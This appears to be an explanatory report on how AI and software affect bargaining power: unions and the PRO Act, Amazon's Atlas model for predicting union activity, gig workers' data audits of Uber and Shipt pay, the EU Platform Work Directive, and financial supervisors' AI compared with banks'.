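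The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that supports unions, applied the idea to AI in November 2026. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions let them act on that knowledge. Unions have already bargained for limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. To extend such gains, the institute wants Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

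The PRO Act addresses all the obstacles that AI leaves in place. It would fine employers who punish workers for organising, which should reduce the fear of reprisal. It would let unions charge a fee to everyone their contract covers, including non-members, which limits free riding. It would also stop firms from permanently replacing strikers, so workers could strike without losing their jobs. That protection would help less if software can do the work during the strike. The industry-wide arrangements that the Roosevelt Institute explores would go further by covering people in workplaces that have no union.

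These proposals suggest that their advocates don't expect opposing power to arise by itself, at least among workers. They also revive Berle and Adams's objection to Galbraith, because a group needs political influence to win a law that would help it organise. American workers won such a law in 1935, when industry could not run without them. O'Connor notes that Congress curtailed union power about a dozen years later with the Taft-Hartley Act. The House of Representatives passed the PRO Act in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never passed it.

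## Do AI tools help unions more than they help employers?

Union officials need to know the contract, past grievance rulings, the company's accounts and the law, often without a lawyer to help. AI could do much of the reading and writing this involves. If the payroll clerk had a union, her representative could use a chatbot to find earlier grievances like hers and the contract clause on redundancy. Before the next round of bargaining, the union could search for clauses that other unions have won, for example in the Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of American contract terms on technology. The union could also use AI to test the employer's claim that it can't afford a pay rise, answer members' routine questions and translate its messages.

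All of that makes the union better at analysis, but recruiting members depends more on trust. Organisers have to learn who knows whom in a workplace, which they call power mapping, and this takes many one-to-one conversations (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*). Software could store the map and suggest whom to approach next, but a nervous clerk is more likely to sign a union card if a colleague she trusts asks her to.

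*UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) describes how UNITE HERE, which represents American hotel and casino workers, works with software developers to build tools for its members. Some of the union's best results came from members' own records. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers documented the bartending they still had to do, and won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history. Housekeepers in Las Vegas gathered data to win back the right to choose the order in which they clean rooms. The union chose to publicise these successes, so they don't show how often the approach works. Workers can also keep such records without AI, though AI might make this easier for a union with few staff.

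### How employers watch for organising

Employers have used software to find out where workers might organise, and sometimes which workers might support a union. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji collect examples in *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a paper for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, two American advocacy groups. The meal-kit company HelloFresh reportedly tracked social media posts about a union campaign and flagged them as spam. In 2021 IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions, gathered details of hospital workers' finances, health, family background and temperament, and scored the workers on how likely they were to support a union. Littler, the law firm whose survey of European employers found more AI-assisted disputes, has used "heat maps" that show where a client is vulnerable to a union.

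These cases come largely from leaks and news reports, which can't show how common such scoring is. Surveys of union organisers show the trend better. Organisers reported electronic surveillance by employers in 14% of private-sector union elections between 1999 and 2003, and in 32% between 2016 and 2021. They may have missed some surveillance or suspected it where there was none, and the surveys ended before chatbots became widespread.

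Reiber and colleagues studied how employers use technology during union campaigns, using 142 documents about drives at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including legal filings, leaked memos and organisers' accounts. They identified four tactics that all three employers used. Surveillance was the most common. "Spacing" keeps workers apart, for example by using scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores. "Screaming" floods workers with anti-union messages, which Amazon sent through the app its staff needed for work. "Scabbing" replaces people who strike.

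The last of these most directly affects leverage, because it leaves the employer better off without a deal. Amazon rerouted orders and replaced strikers with drivers from its gig-work app. Boston University had access to course material that striking teachers had stored in its online teaching system, which made the teachers easier to replace. Most of this was ordinary software rather than AI, but AI that can do the strikers' work would make the same tactic more powerful.

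The study is openly partisan. Reiber helped organise the Boston University union, and he and his colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, including Starbucks' denial that it closed stores because of unions. They also chose campaigns in which technology played a large part, so their results don't show how often employers behave this way. But the study does include evidence that technology can help both sides at once. Starbucks organisers used social media to connect workers in scattered stores, which also gave the company a new place to watch them.

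### Amazon's Atlas

The most detailed evidence concerns Atlas, a model Amazon uses to estimate the risk of union activity at each of its sites. It came to light through a dispute in British Columbia. In July 2025 the province's labour board let Unifor, a Canadian union, represent workers at an Amazon warehouse near Vancouver without a vote, because Amazon had interfered in their campaign. Unifor later obtained internal Amazon documents from 2024.

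*Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) describes how Atlas works. Its hundreds of inputs include injuries, staff turnover, the local minimum wage, warehouse temperature and the distance to other workplaces with union activity. Amazon also collects workers' comments from its internal message board, their answers to daily questions and posts on Reddit. AI picks out common phrases, and the model accounts for how many people reacted to each comment. Managers separately record events such as workers signing union cards or bringing them demands as a group, and score each event's severity.

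Atlas then gives each site a score between 100 and 900, with low scores meaning a high risk of union activity, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026). The scores fall into five tiers. In 2024 the highest-risk tier held 16 warehouses, two of them in Britain. Another was in Staten Island, New York, where the main complaints included toilet breaks, rest breaks and temperature. Amazon judged the threat at four of the 16 serious enough to justify sending a "rapid response" team.

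An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company uses Atlas to counter union activity, saying that it covers buildings rather than individuals, that Amazon doesn't track employees' opinions or union membership, and that the scores show where staff need more support. The documents confirm that the scores apply to sites, but a rapid response team that specialises in opposing unions is hard to reconcile with the denial. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reports that other training material, which seems to come from the same set of documents, tells managers to find influential employees, talk to them often and encourage them to share facts about the union with colleagues. A site score can therefore lead managers to individuals without naming anyone. The same material forbids managers to threaten, interrogate or spy on workers, and Amazon says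 it has followed the law.

Amazon hardly needed a prediction for some of the sites in the top tier. One of the British warehouses had an active organising campaign and the other had already had strikes. The model would be more useful at sites in the second tier, where Amazon had noticed only early signs, such as a rise in negative comments. It doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Suppose a company has 1,000 sites, and 20 of them will see an organising drive this year. Its model flags 50 sites, including 15 of those 20. Most of the warnings are wrong, but the company can reach three-quarters of the drives by watching 5% of its sites. A wrong warning may lead only to an unnecessary visit from a manager, whereas an organiser who trusts the wrong colleague can lose her job.

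Workers might benefit if fear of a union leads the company to respond to a warning by fixing the toilets or raising pay. Reiber and colleagues suspect that such improvements are small and that companies may withdraw them once the risk has passed. Without a contract, workers would have no way to stop that.

### Data, money and the law

A union could build a crude version of Atlas, because local minimum wages, Reddit posts and official records of safety violations are often public, and AI makes them much easier to collect and sort. But the employer also knows, from running the business, who has left, who is off sick and what workers say on its message board. A union has to ask for this information, gather it from members or win a right to see it.

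Suppose a warehouse uses software to report slow workers for discipline, and managers act on 30% of the reports about union supporters but 10% of those about other workers. A union official could expose the bias by comparing the rates in a spreadsheet, but would need the records first. American federal law doesn't make employers disclose how they monitor staff, so AI can do little for the union until someone obtains the records.

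Employers can also spend much more than unions. Frerick and colleagues cite an estimate that American employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms to keep unions out. UnityPoint, a hospital in Iowa, spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on consultants during one campaign. AI may reduce that cost too. Companies such as Perceptyx sell software that combines staff surveys with sales and productivity data to predict which teams are likely to organise, a job that consultants used to do by hand. Cheaper analysis helps both small unions and small employers that could not afford it before.

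American law only partly protects organising workers from monitoring by their employers. It forbids unusual surveillance that would tend to discourage workers from acting together, but an employer may keep using a system it installed before the organising began, provided it doesn't aim the system at union supporters. Frerick and colleagues point out that this rewards employers for installing monitoring early. A worker who thinks her employer punished her for organising has to show that the employer knew about her organising and that hostility to it played a part. The employer can still win by showing that it would have disciplined her anyway, and software that records every slow minute gives it plenty of reasons to cite.

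A comparison between two Amazon warehouses suggests how much the law matters. Workers at a site in Staten Island voted for a union in 2022 but still had no contract more than four years later. In British Columbia, where the labour board has more power, the board ordered Amazon to negotiate with Unifor. In August 2026 it sent the dispute to arbitration, in which an outsider can set the terms of a first contract. Amazon has fought the union's recognition in court, so the outcome is not certain. The board's power to impose a result seems to have helped the union more than Amazon's internal documents on how it trains managers. In May the board had barred Unifor from using those documents in its cases because its complaints hadn't mentioned training.

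While a union is trying to get established, employers probably gain more from AI than organisers do, because employers have more data and can act on a rough prediction at little risk. Unions have a better chance of keeping up once they have a contract, because they can use AI to find breaches and take them to someone who can order a remedy.

### What has limited algorithmic management

Unions have had some success in limiting algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. The president of the journalists' union NewsGuild told Axios that the union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). To find out how common such terms are, *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) surveyed 1,634 American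 union members in January and February 2025. It asked whether their contracts required employers to take any of six steps, including notifying workers of new monitoring tools, limiting the data collected and letting workers dispute decisions based on it.

About 38% said their contract had at least one such clause, but the real share could be much higher because nearly half of members didn't know enough about their contract to answer. Clauses requiring notice were the most common. Clauses giving workers access to the data were the rarest, although a union would need that access most if it wanted to analyse the data with AI. The clauses were not concentrated in the industries where workers report the most automated management.

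Members who reported more clauses agreed more strongly that they had meaningful input into how their employer uses technology. Each extra clause was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement on a five-point scale, after adjusting for industry, union and personal characteristics, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's appendix to the survey. The clauses may have given members that input. But active unions may both win more clauses and involve their members more, and members who feel involved may know their contracts better and so report more clauses.

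Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested what happens when workers can change a system before their employer introduces it. Workers at three manufacturers in Germany tried a simulated algorithmic management system and discussed how to alter it with managers and works councils, which are elected bodies that represent employees. Together they agreed on designs that they thought would improve jobs and keep the productivity gains. These were participants' judgements of a simulation, and Milanez wants to repeat the work with more people, industries and countries. German law also gives works councils a say over technology that monitors staff, so these managers were used to reaching agreement with them.

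Few workers elsewhere can expect the same treatment. In an OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about algorithmic management, but they mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining should also cover the system's design. In an October 2026 survey, 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

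UNITE HERE won that kind of right several years before AI chatbots became widespread. The problem began when hotels gave housekeepers an app that sent them to one room at a time, often back and forth across the building with heavy carts. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union demanded a say over all new technology rather than over one app at a time. Under the new terms, managers must give notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before using it. Marriott agreed to 165 days' notice, Fortune reported. Workers displaced by technology also get severance pay and a right to be recalled. About a quarter of the union's members had such rights by the end of 2019, and about two-thirds have them now.

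The union got these terms by striking at Marriott and preparing to strike in Las Vegas, where technology was the last issue settled. The hotels still needed people to clean the rooms, since most new technology in the industry has changed jobs rather than eliminated them. The cocktail servers' records were later worth money because an arbitrator could order the casinos to pay. A union of payroll clerks could keep equally good records and analyse them with better software, but it would need a similar contract and would have to win it while the employer still needed the clerks.

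## Can gig workers use their own data against the algorithms that manage them?

Few app-based drivers and couriers have a union contract that requires the company to explain its software. In Europe, though, they have a legal right to the data the company holds about them, and campaigners have used that right to investigate how platforms set pay and dismiss people.

Platforms know far more about gig work than the workers do. Uber records what every passenger paid and what every driver received, while each driver sees only part of the record for her own trips. As Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, British drivers could once work out Uber's share because it was a fixed percentage of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for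 each trip. Drivers' weekly reports stopped showing fares, and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. A driver who earns less than last year can't tell whether the software pays her less, more drivers are competing for the same trips, or she has been unlucky.

### From an access request to a finding

The right to see the data comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and Britain kept a version of it after Brexit. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and, if software alone makes important decisions about them, for an explanation of its logic. Article 22 restricts such decisions when they seriously affect someone, as a dismissal does. Both articles also protect ordinary employees, so the payroll clerk could ask what her employer's redundancy software recorded about her. But to find out whether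 the software marked down everyone who had taken sick leave, she and her colleagues would have to pool their files.

Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that represents gig workers, helps drivers use their own data against the algorithms that manage them. Each driver signs an affidavit that lets WIE request her data. Uber usually returns 40 to 45 files, which need a lot of cleaning before they make sense. The files contain no trip number, so an analyst has to match payments to trips by time. For about a year from February 2022, the fare field also no longer showed what passengers had paid.

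Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, worked with WIE for two years. They asked 15 drivers what to measure, wrote software to clean the files and analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Counting waiting time as work, as a British employment tribunal had done, they found that average hourly pay, after inflation but before costs such as fuel, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour.

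Uber had said its share remained stable, and the average across all trips was still 25%. But Uber now took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, which let it earn more without changing the average. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, the two percentages average 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40 instead of the £10 it would keep at a fixed 25%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70.

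The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the 100,000 or so in Britain, and those who sign up with WIE may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. Demand and the number of drivers were also changing, so the study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The evidence about Uber's share of each fare is stronger, because the pricing software sets that share directly.

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict what a trip would pay from details such as its distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, although one trained on 2023 trips worked well for 2024. Drivers who had spent years learning which trips were worth taking therefore had to start again, and Uber can force them to do so again by changing the software.

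An AI coding agent could now write much of the software that cleans and matches the files, making the next audit cheaper. But it couldn't make Uber answer the requests, and getting answers often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. So far the audit has documented drivers' pay but hasn't raised it. WIE uses the results in its campaigns. In May 2026 the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, called for a ban on dynamic pay, as Richard Partington (2026) reported in The Guardian.

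### What courts and regulators have made platforms do

WIE has also supported cases in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* describes three that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal together, each involving no more than six drivers. In one, drivers challenged their dismissal by Uber's software. In another, they asked how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. In the third, drivers for Ola, a competitor, asked to see the "fraud probability score" it gave them and how it allocated trips.

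The court ruled for the drivers on most of the main points on 4 April 2023. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found these reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to barristers at Fountain Court Chambers. The decisions therefore counted as fully automated. The court also held that companies can't use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining such decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to tell the dismissed drivers which factors its software had considered and how much weight each carried, so that they could contest the result, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union, ADCU.

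Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. That was a large sum for the two dismissed drivers in the case, one in Britain and one in Portugal, but a small one for Uber. Other drivers saw less change. The files that Binns and colleagues analysed reached WIE between October 2023 and December 2024, after the rulings, and still lacked trip numbers.

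Drivers' complaints cost Uber far more once a regulator took them up. After 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Dutch data protection authority investigated how Uber had suspended or removed drivers between 2018 and 2022. It found that software had done this without human involvement, based on suspected fraud or low passenger ratings. The fine was €824.99 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber had since stopped the practice, which makes this the clearest case here of a platform dropping a practice that workers objected to. But the fine came about four years after the last incidents, and it goes to the state rather than to the drivers who lost income. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against it are also unresolved, according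 to Rijo (2026), *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

The newest case is a collective action over pay, which a related foundation, WIE International, filed against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that British drivers claim to have lost £5,300 a year each. The foundation alleges that Uber lets software alone decide pay, in breach of the GDPR, and that it unlawfully trained the software on drivers' past data. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

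Few drivers could afford to sue a company of Uber's size over £5,300. But if all 100,000 British drivers had lost that much, the total would be £530 million a year, which is enough to interest an investor. Innsworth Capital, which finances lawsuits, is paying for the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems*. Such funders normally take a share of any winnings. Unlike a published audit, a victory could make dynamic pay expensive for Uber.

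### Audits without a right to the data

In the United States, federal law gives gig workers no general right to their data, so worker groups collect it themselves. Shipt, a delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, or $12.50 for a $100 order, as Calacci explains in *Bargaining with the algorithm*. In 2020 it moved to a formula it kept secret. Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with Shipt's workers to build a text-message service that collected their pay records. Software then compared each payment with what the old formula would have given.

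*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) reports that, among 140 workers, average pay per order rose under Shipt's new system, but 41% received a pay cut that Shipt had not announced. According to MIT News, an earlier analysis of the same change found that those who lost money were earning 11% less. In October 2020 a group of workers in Birmingham, Alabama, went on strike over the new system. The calculator could show the strikers how much they had lost, but Shipt had about 200,000 workers and could probably manage without them for a while.

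A drivers' union in Colorado used its members' data to lobby for a law after a bill to make ride-hailing companies more transparent failed there in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they then built with the union. A driver links her Uber account through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data, and FairFare calculates Uber's share of each fare.

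The union recruited 45 drivers, and Uber's average share across their 76,625 trips was 30%. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55%, so the average was less damaging to Uber than many of them expected. Organisers found extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept at least 80%, more useful in negotiations.

Colorado passed the law in 2024. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies have had to show both driver and passenger, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. FairFare may have helped. The two organisers the researchers interviewed thought it had strengthened their arguments and influenced the bill's wording. But Calacci and colleagues could not trace any particular phrase to their data, and one of them worked part-time for the union. The law sets no minimum pay and no limit on the company's share, so Uber may still take 50% of a fare.

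### Why worker data collectives struggle to last

Driver's Seat, an American co-operative founded in 2019, tried to fund itself from drivers' data. It gave drivers a free app for tracking their earnings and planned to sell the pooled data to local and state governments, according to the DRK Foundation, which backs social enterprises. It had tracked more than 5 million trips by 2023, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, another supporter. By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory described it as in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and listed difficulties finding funding and competing for market share.

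The app now belongs to the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a Princeton research group that also runs FairFare. Former members of the co-operative have to open new accounts, according to the app's listing, *WAO Driver's Seat*. *Designing for Efficiency* (2025), a Princeton thesis, found that the app had lacked regular updates and no longer fully met drivers' needs.

Olson's free-rider problem helps explain why it is hard to get drivers to contribute their data. Pooled data is most useful for campaigns and new laws, which help every driver whether or not they contributed. Contributing also carries some risk, since a platform might identify a driver from her trips, and the Colorado organisers said that some drivers remained wary however often they were asked. Driver's Seat gave contributors an earnings tracker, but this put it in competition with commercial apps.

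These projects also need new data continually, because last year's pay data is of little use once a platform changes its pricing. FairFare depends on Argyle, whose Lyft data did not include passengers' fares when the researchers built the tool, so they could study only Uber. Platforms may also withdraw the access these tools rely on.

Platforms can pay their engineers from fares, while the collectives mostly depend on grants. The Observatory has received funding from the Mozilla Tech Fund, and WIE from the Open Society Foundations, Trust for London and others. AI should make it cheaper to maintain an app and analyse its data, so a small group might survive on a smaller grant, though it would still have to keep persuading drivers to join.

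### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to protect the about 43 million people in its member states who work through apps. Platforms will have to tell workers about automated systems and let them request human review of significant decisions and contest the outcome, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also covers software that only supports a human decision, so a platform couldn't avoid these duties by adding a token review like Uber's. Workers' representatives will receive information too, which should spare them some of the work of gathering it one request at a time.

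Under the directive, a worker will also be legally presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). This could raise pay more than any audit has, because employees are entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay even if they know little about the algorithm.

However, a directive binds governments, and a courier normally can't enforce it against a platform until her country passes its own law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, of the 27 member states, met the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, wrote that about half of the late countries were debating bills and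 that France was still drafting one. Late states risk fines. No government voted against the directive, though Germany abstained, and *Zero for 27* objects that EU procedure lets any government undo a shared decision by doing nothing. Unions fear that some countries will use the new laws to weaken protections they already have.

Subcontracting may limit the directive's effect even where governments implement it. The presumption of employment helps couriers whom a platform wrongly treats as self-employed, but it does less for those already employed by a small subcontractor that supplies the platform with riders. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe this as a structural problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher think banning subcontracted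 labour would help.

The directive doesn't cover British drivers, but their experience suggests that better legal status may not be enough either. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that Uber drivers are workers with a right to the minimum wage, and that time spent logged in and available for trips counts as working time. Uber still pays them only from the moment they accept a trip. Binns and colleagues found that in most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

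## Are regulators' AI tools keeping pace with the firms they supervise?

Drivers who wanted to check Uber's pay software had to request their records individually, and the files they received were incomplete. A bank supervisor has much more leverage. Banks must regularly send it their accounts, and it can demand more information, fine a bank or withdraw its licence. AI might help it use that leverage on more banks, but the banks are adopting AI too.

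Regulators use software, increasingly with AI, to collect and analyse data on the firms they supervise. They call it suptech, short for supervisory technology. Finance is a good place to test whether regulators can keep up, because several surveys have measured the use of AI by regulators and firms.

### From a bank's filings to a supervisor's call

Brazil's central bank has run a suptech system since the end of 2010. Banks and other lenders file their balance sheets every month or quarter, and software checks the figures' reliability with consistency tests and validation rules. It then compares each lender with its own past and with similar lenders, and looks for figures that contradict one another. For example, it would raise an alert if a bank's head office reported 10 billion reais of deposits but its branches' figures added up to 10.4 billion. It might also raise one if a bank's capital,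 which absorbs its losses, fell quickly over a few months, even if it stayed above the legal minimum.

The alert goes to an analyst in the central bank's monitoring unit, who investigates and writes a notice explaining the concern. A supervision department then asks the bank concerned for more information and decides what to do. Its response can range from an email exchange to a visit.

*The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) covers 1,285 Brazilian lenders. Between 2010 and 2022, supervisors acted on alerts about 204 of them, and half the cases took 25 days or less to resolve. Over the next two years, those lenders reported about 20% more problem loans than they otherwise would have, judging by lenders that supervisors had not contacted.

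The banks seem to have been admitting to risks they had understated, rather than reporting loans that had got worse, since they also lowered their ratings of their riskiest borrowers, bringing them closer to other banks' ratings of the same companies. They then cut lending by about 5%, compared with other borrowers, to companies that were behind on their payments.

Very few of the alerts concerned loans, so the banks were correcting figures that the supervisor had mostly not asked about. Other banks headquartered in the same municipality corrected theirs too. Yet the supervisor had imposed no fines, published nothing and demanded no extra capital. Degryse and colleagues think the contact showed banks what the supervisor expected and how much it could find out. Even a polite email also carries some threat, because banks know the supervisor can inspect, penalise and eventually close a bank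 that ignores it.

The alerts tended to concern larger, less well capitalised lenders, so the researchers also compared these lenders with similar ones and checked that the two groups had been moving in parallel before the alerts. But the study measures the combined effect of the software and the people who followed up its alerts, so it can't show how many of the same problems inspectors would have found without the software.

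The checks are also simple by today's standards. The system began about twelve years before ChatGPT, and the study's examples compare financial ratios and totals. A supervisor may not need the latest AI to change what banks do.

### How large the gap is

Most supervisors don't have the latest AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) provides the most direct comparison, based on surveys of 130 regulators and central banks and 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. On a five-stage scale, 40% of firms placed themselves in the top two stages, "scaling" or "transforming", compared with 20% of regulators. At the top stage alone, the figures were 14% and 2%. About 52% of firms were at least piloting AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement, compared with 28% of regulators.

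Regulators in poorer countries were furthest behind, with only 10% in the top two stages compared with 33% in rich countries. All these figures are self-assessments by volunteers, and organisations keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. Only two of the 130 regulators were in North America.

The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, a survey of 148 supervisors, suggests a much wider gap in generative AI. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in an article for S&P Global, report that 2% of the supervisors had it in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it. The categories differ slightly, because sustained use also required continuous improvement. Counting limited deployment on both sides raises the figures to 18% and 73%, which narrows the gap from a factor of fifteen to a factor of four. One of the survey's publishers, Digital Transformation Solutions,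 co-wrote the article and runs a catalogue of suptech tools, so it may benefit if supervisors adopt more of them.

By contrast, Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* shows the share of authorities using AI for supervision rising from 24% in 2025 to about three-quarters in 2026. The 2025 figure represents only eight of 33 institutions, surveyed in Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*. The 2026 figure represents 26 of 35. The two surveys may also have covered different institutions.

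| Survey | Supervisors | What it counted | Share of supervisors | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, late 2025 to January 2026 | 130 | AI at one of the top two of five stages | 20% | 40% |
| The same survey | 130 | AI at the top stage | 2% | 14% |
| *State of SupTech Report 2025* | 148 | Generative AI in sustained use (firms: fully deployed) | 2% | 30% |
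| The same survey | 148 | Generative AI in limited or sustained use | 18% | 73% |
| Central Banking, 2026 | 35 | Any use of AI for supervision | 74% | not asked |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Central Banking counted any use of AI, and the most common use was summarising. An authority whose staff paste reports into a chatbot would count as a user there but would be at an early stage in the Cambridge survey. Some of the rise is probably real too, since AI has spread quickly. Supervisors seem to recognise the difference between having AI and relying on it. In November 2026 they warned that AI "toys" need to be properly embedded in an authority's work (Central Banking, *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say*, 2026).

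Few regulators rely on AI yet. In the Cambridge survey, they most often used it for market surveillance and detecting misconduct, but only 9% of those responsible for this work had fully deployed it and another 22% were running pilots. None of the surveys measures whether supervisors using AI catch more wrongdoing.

Some authorities have many more suptech tools than others. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) examined why, using a subset of the 2024 SupTech survey covering 112 authorities in 97 countries. Authorities with a dedicated suptech unit had on average 6.5 more tools in operation than comparable ones without, a large difference given that the average authority had about seven. Authorities with all three of a data strategy, a digital transformation strategy and a suptech strategy had about 20 more tools, whereas those with only one of the three had fewer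 than those with none.

The units and strategies may not have caused all of this, since an authority with many tools has more reason to set up a unit to run them. The finding that authorities using public cloud computing are 47 percentage points more likely to have AI tools is less reliable, because only five of the 45 authorities compared used a public cloud.

### What each side spends

Regulators in the Cambridge survey blamed their slow progress on a lack of AI training, skilled staff, good data and technology, all of which cost money. Fernández and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum forecast that the financial sector will invest about $97 billion in AI in 2027. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the world's largest financial regulators, has a total budget of about $2 billion a year.

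That comparison makes supervisors look weaker than they are. The $97 billion is spread across thousands of firms, which use AI mainly to write software, process paperwork and answer customers rather than to outwit regulators. More than half of the firms in the Cambridge survey spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. A supervisor could therefore be far behind the largest banks but better equipped than many of the small firms it oversees.

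Spending on compliance, which means following the rules and proving it, seems a closer match for a supervisor's budget. However, many of the best-known estimates come from companies that sell compliance software and benefit when the cost looks high. The ratio can also overstate the banks' advantage. If 200 banks each spend £5 million a year on compliance and their supervisor has £50 million, the banks outspend it by 20 to 1. But much of their money pays for records and reports that the supervisor uses, such as counts of problem loans, which it then checks.

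If the supervisor orders banks to test their lending software for bias, the banks' compliance spending goes up and the supervisor's job gets easier. It would be better to compare the supervisor's budget with what firms spend on avoiding rules or fighting the supervisor in court, but firms have little reason to publish that figure separately.

### How far a supervisor can get without matching the banks

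A supervisor with poor tools can compensate with larger penalties, as long as the law allows them and the courts uphold them. Suppose a bank could gain £10 million by breaking a rule. If the supervisor has a 10% chance of catching it, a fine deters the bank only if it exceeds £100 million. If better software raises the chance to 25%, a fine of just over £40 million is enough. The supervisor can also threaten to withdraw the bank's licence, which would leave it with almost no business. These powers come from the law, so unlike a worker's leverage, they don't weaken directly when the bank automates.

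Supervisors can also make banks explain their own AI. Examiners have begun asking about it in routine inspections, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and document requests that examiners can use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks.

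Most regulators had made little use of this power at the time of the Cambridge survey. Only 24% collected data on firms' adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Half of the regulators ranked bias among the five biggest risks of AI in finance, but only 5% collected data on it. Nearly two-thirds of firms didn't check their own AI for bias, so regulators that asked for this data would often have found none. Although bias is difficult to measure, regulators don't need AI to ask firms whether they check for it.

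Simple tools are less useful when the harm doesn't show up as a wrong total, and in these cases banks' progress with AI does make supervision harder. The Brazilian software can catch a bank whose deposits don't add up, because accounts follow known rules. But a bank whose lending model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group could still have accounts that balance. To find that kind of harm, a supervisor has to examine the model and its decisions, and 54% of supervisors in the *State of SupTech Report 2025* said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models.

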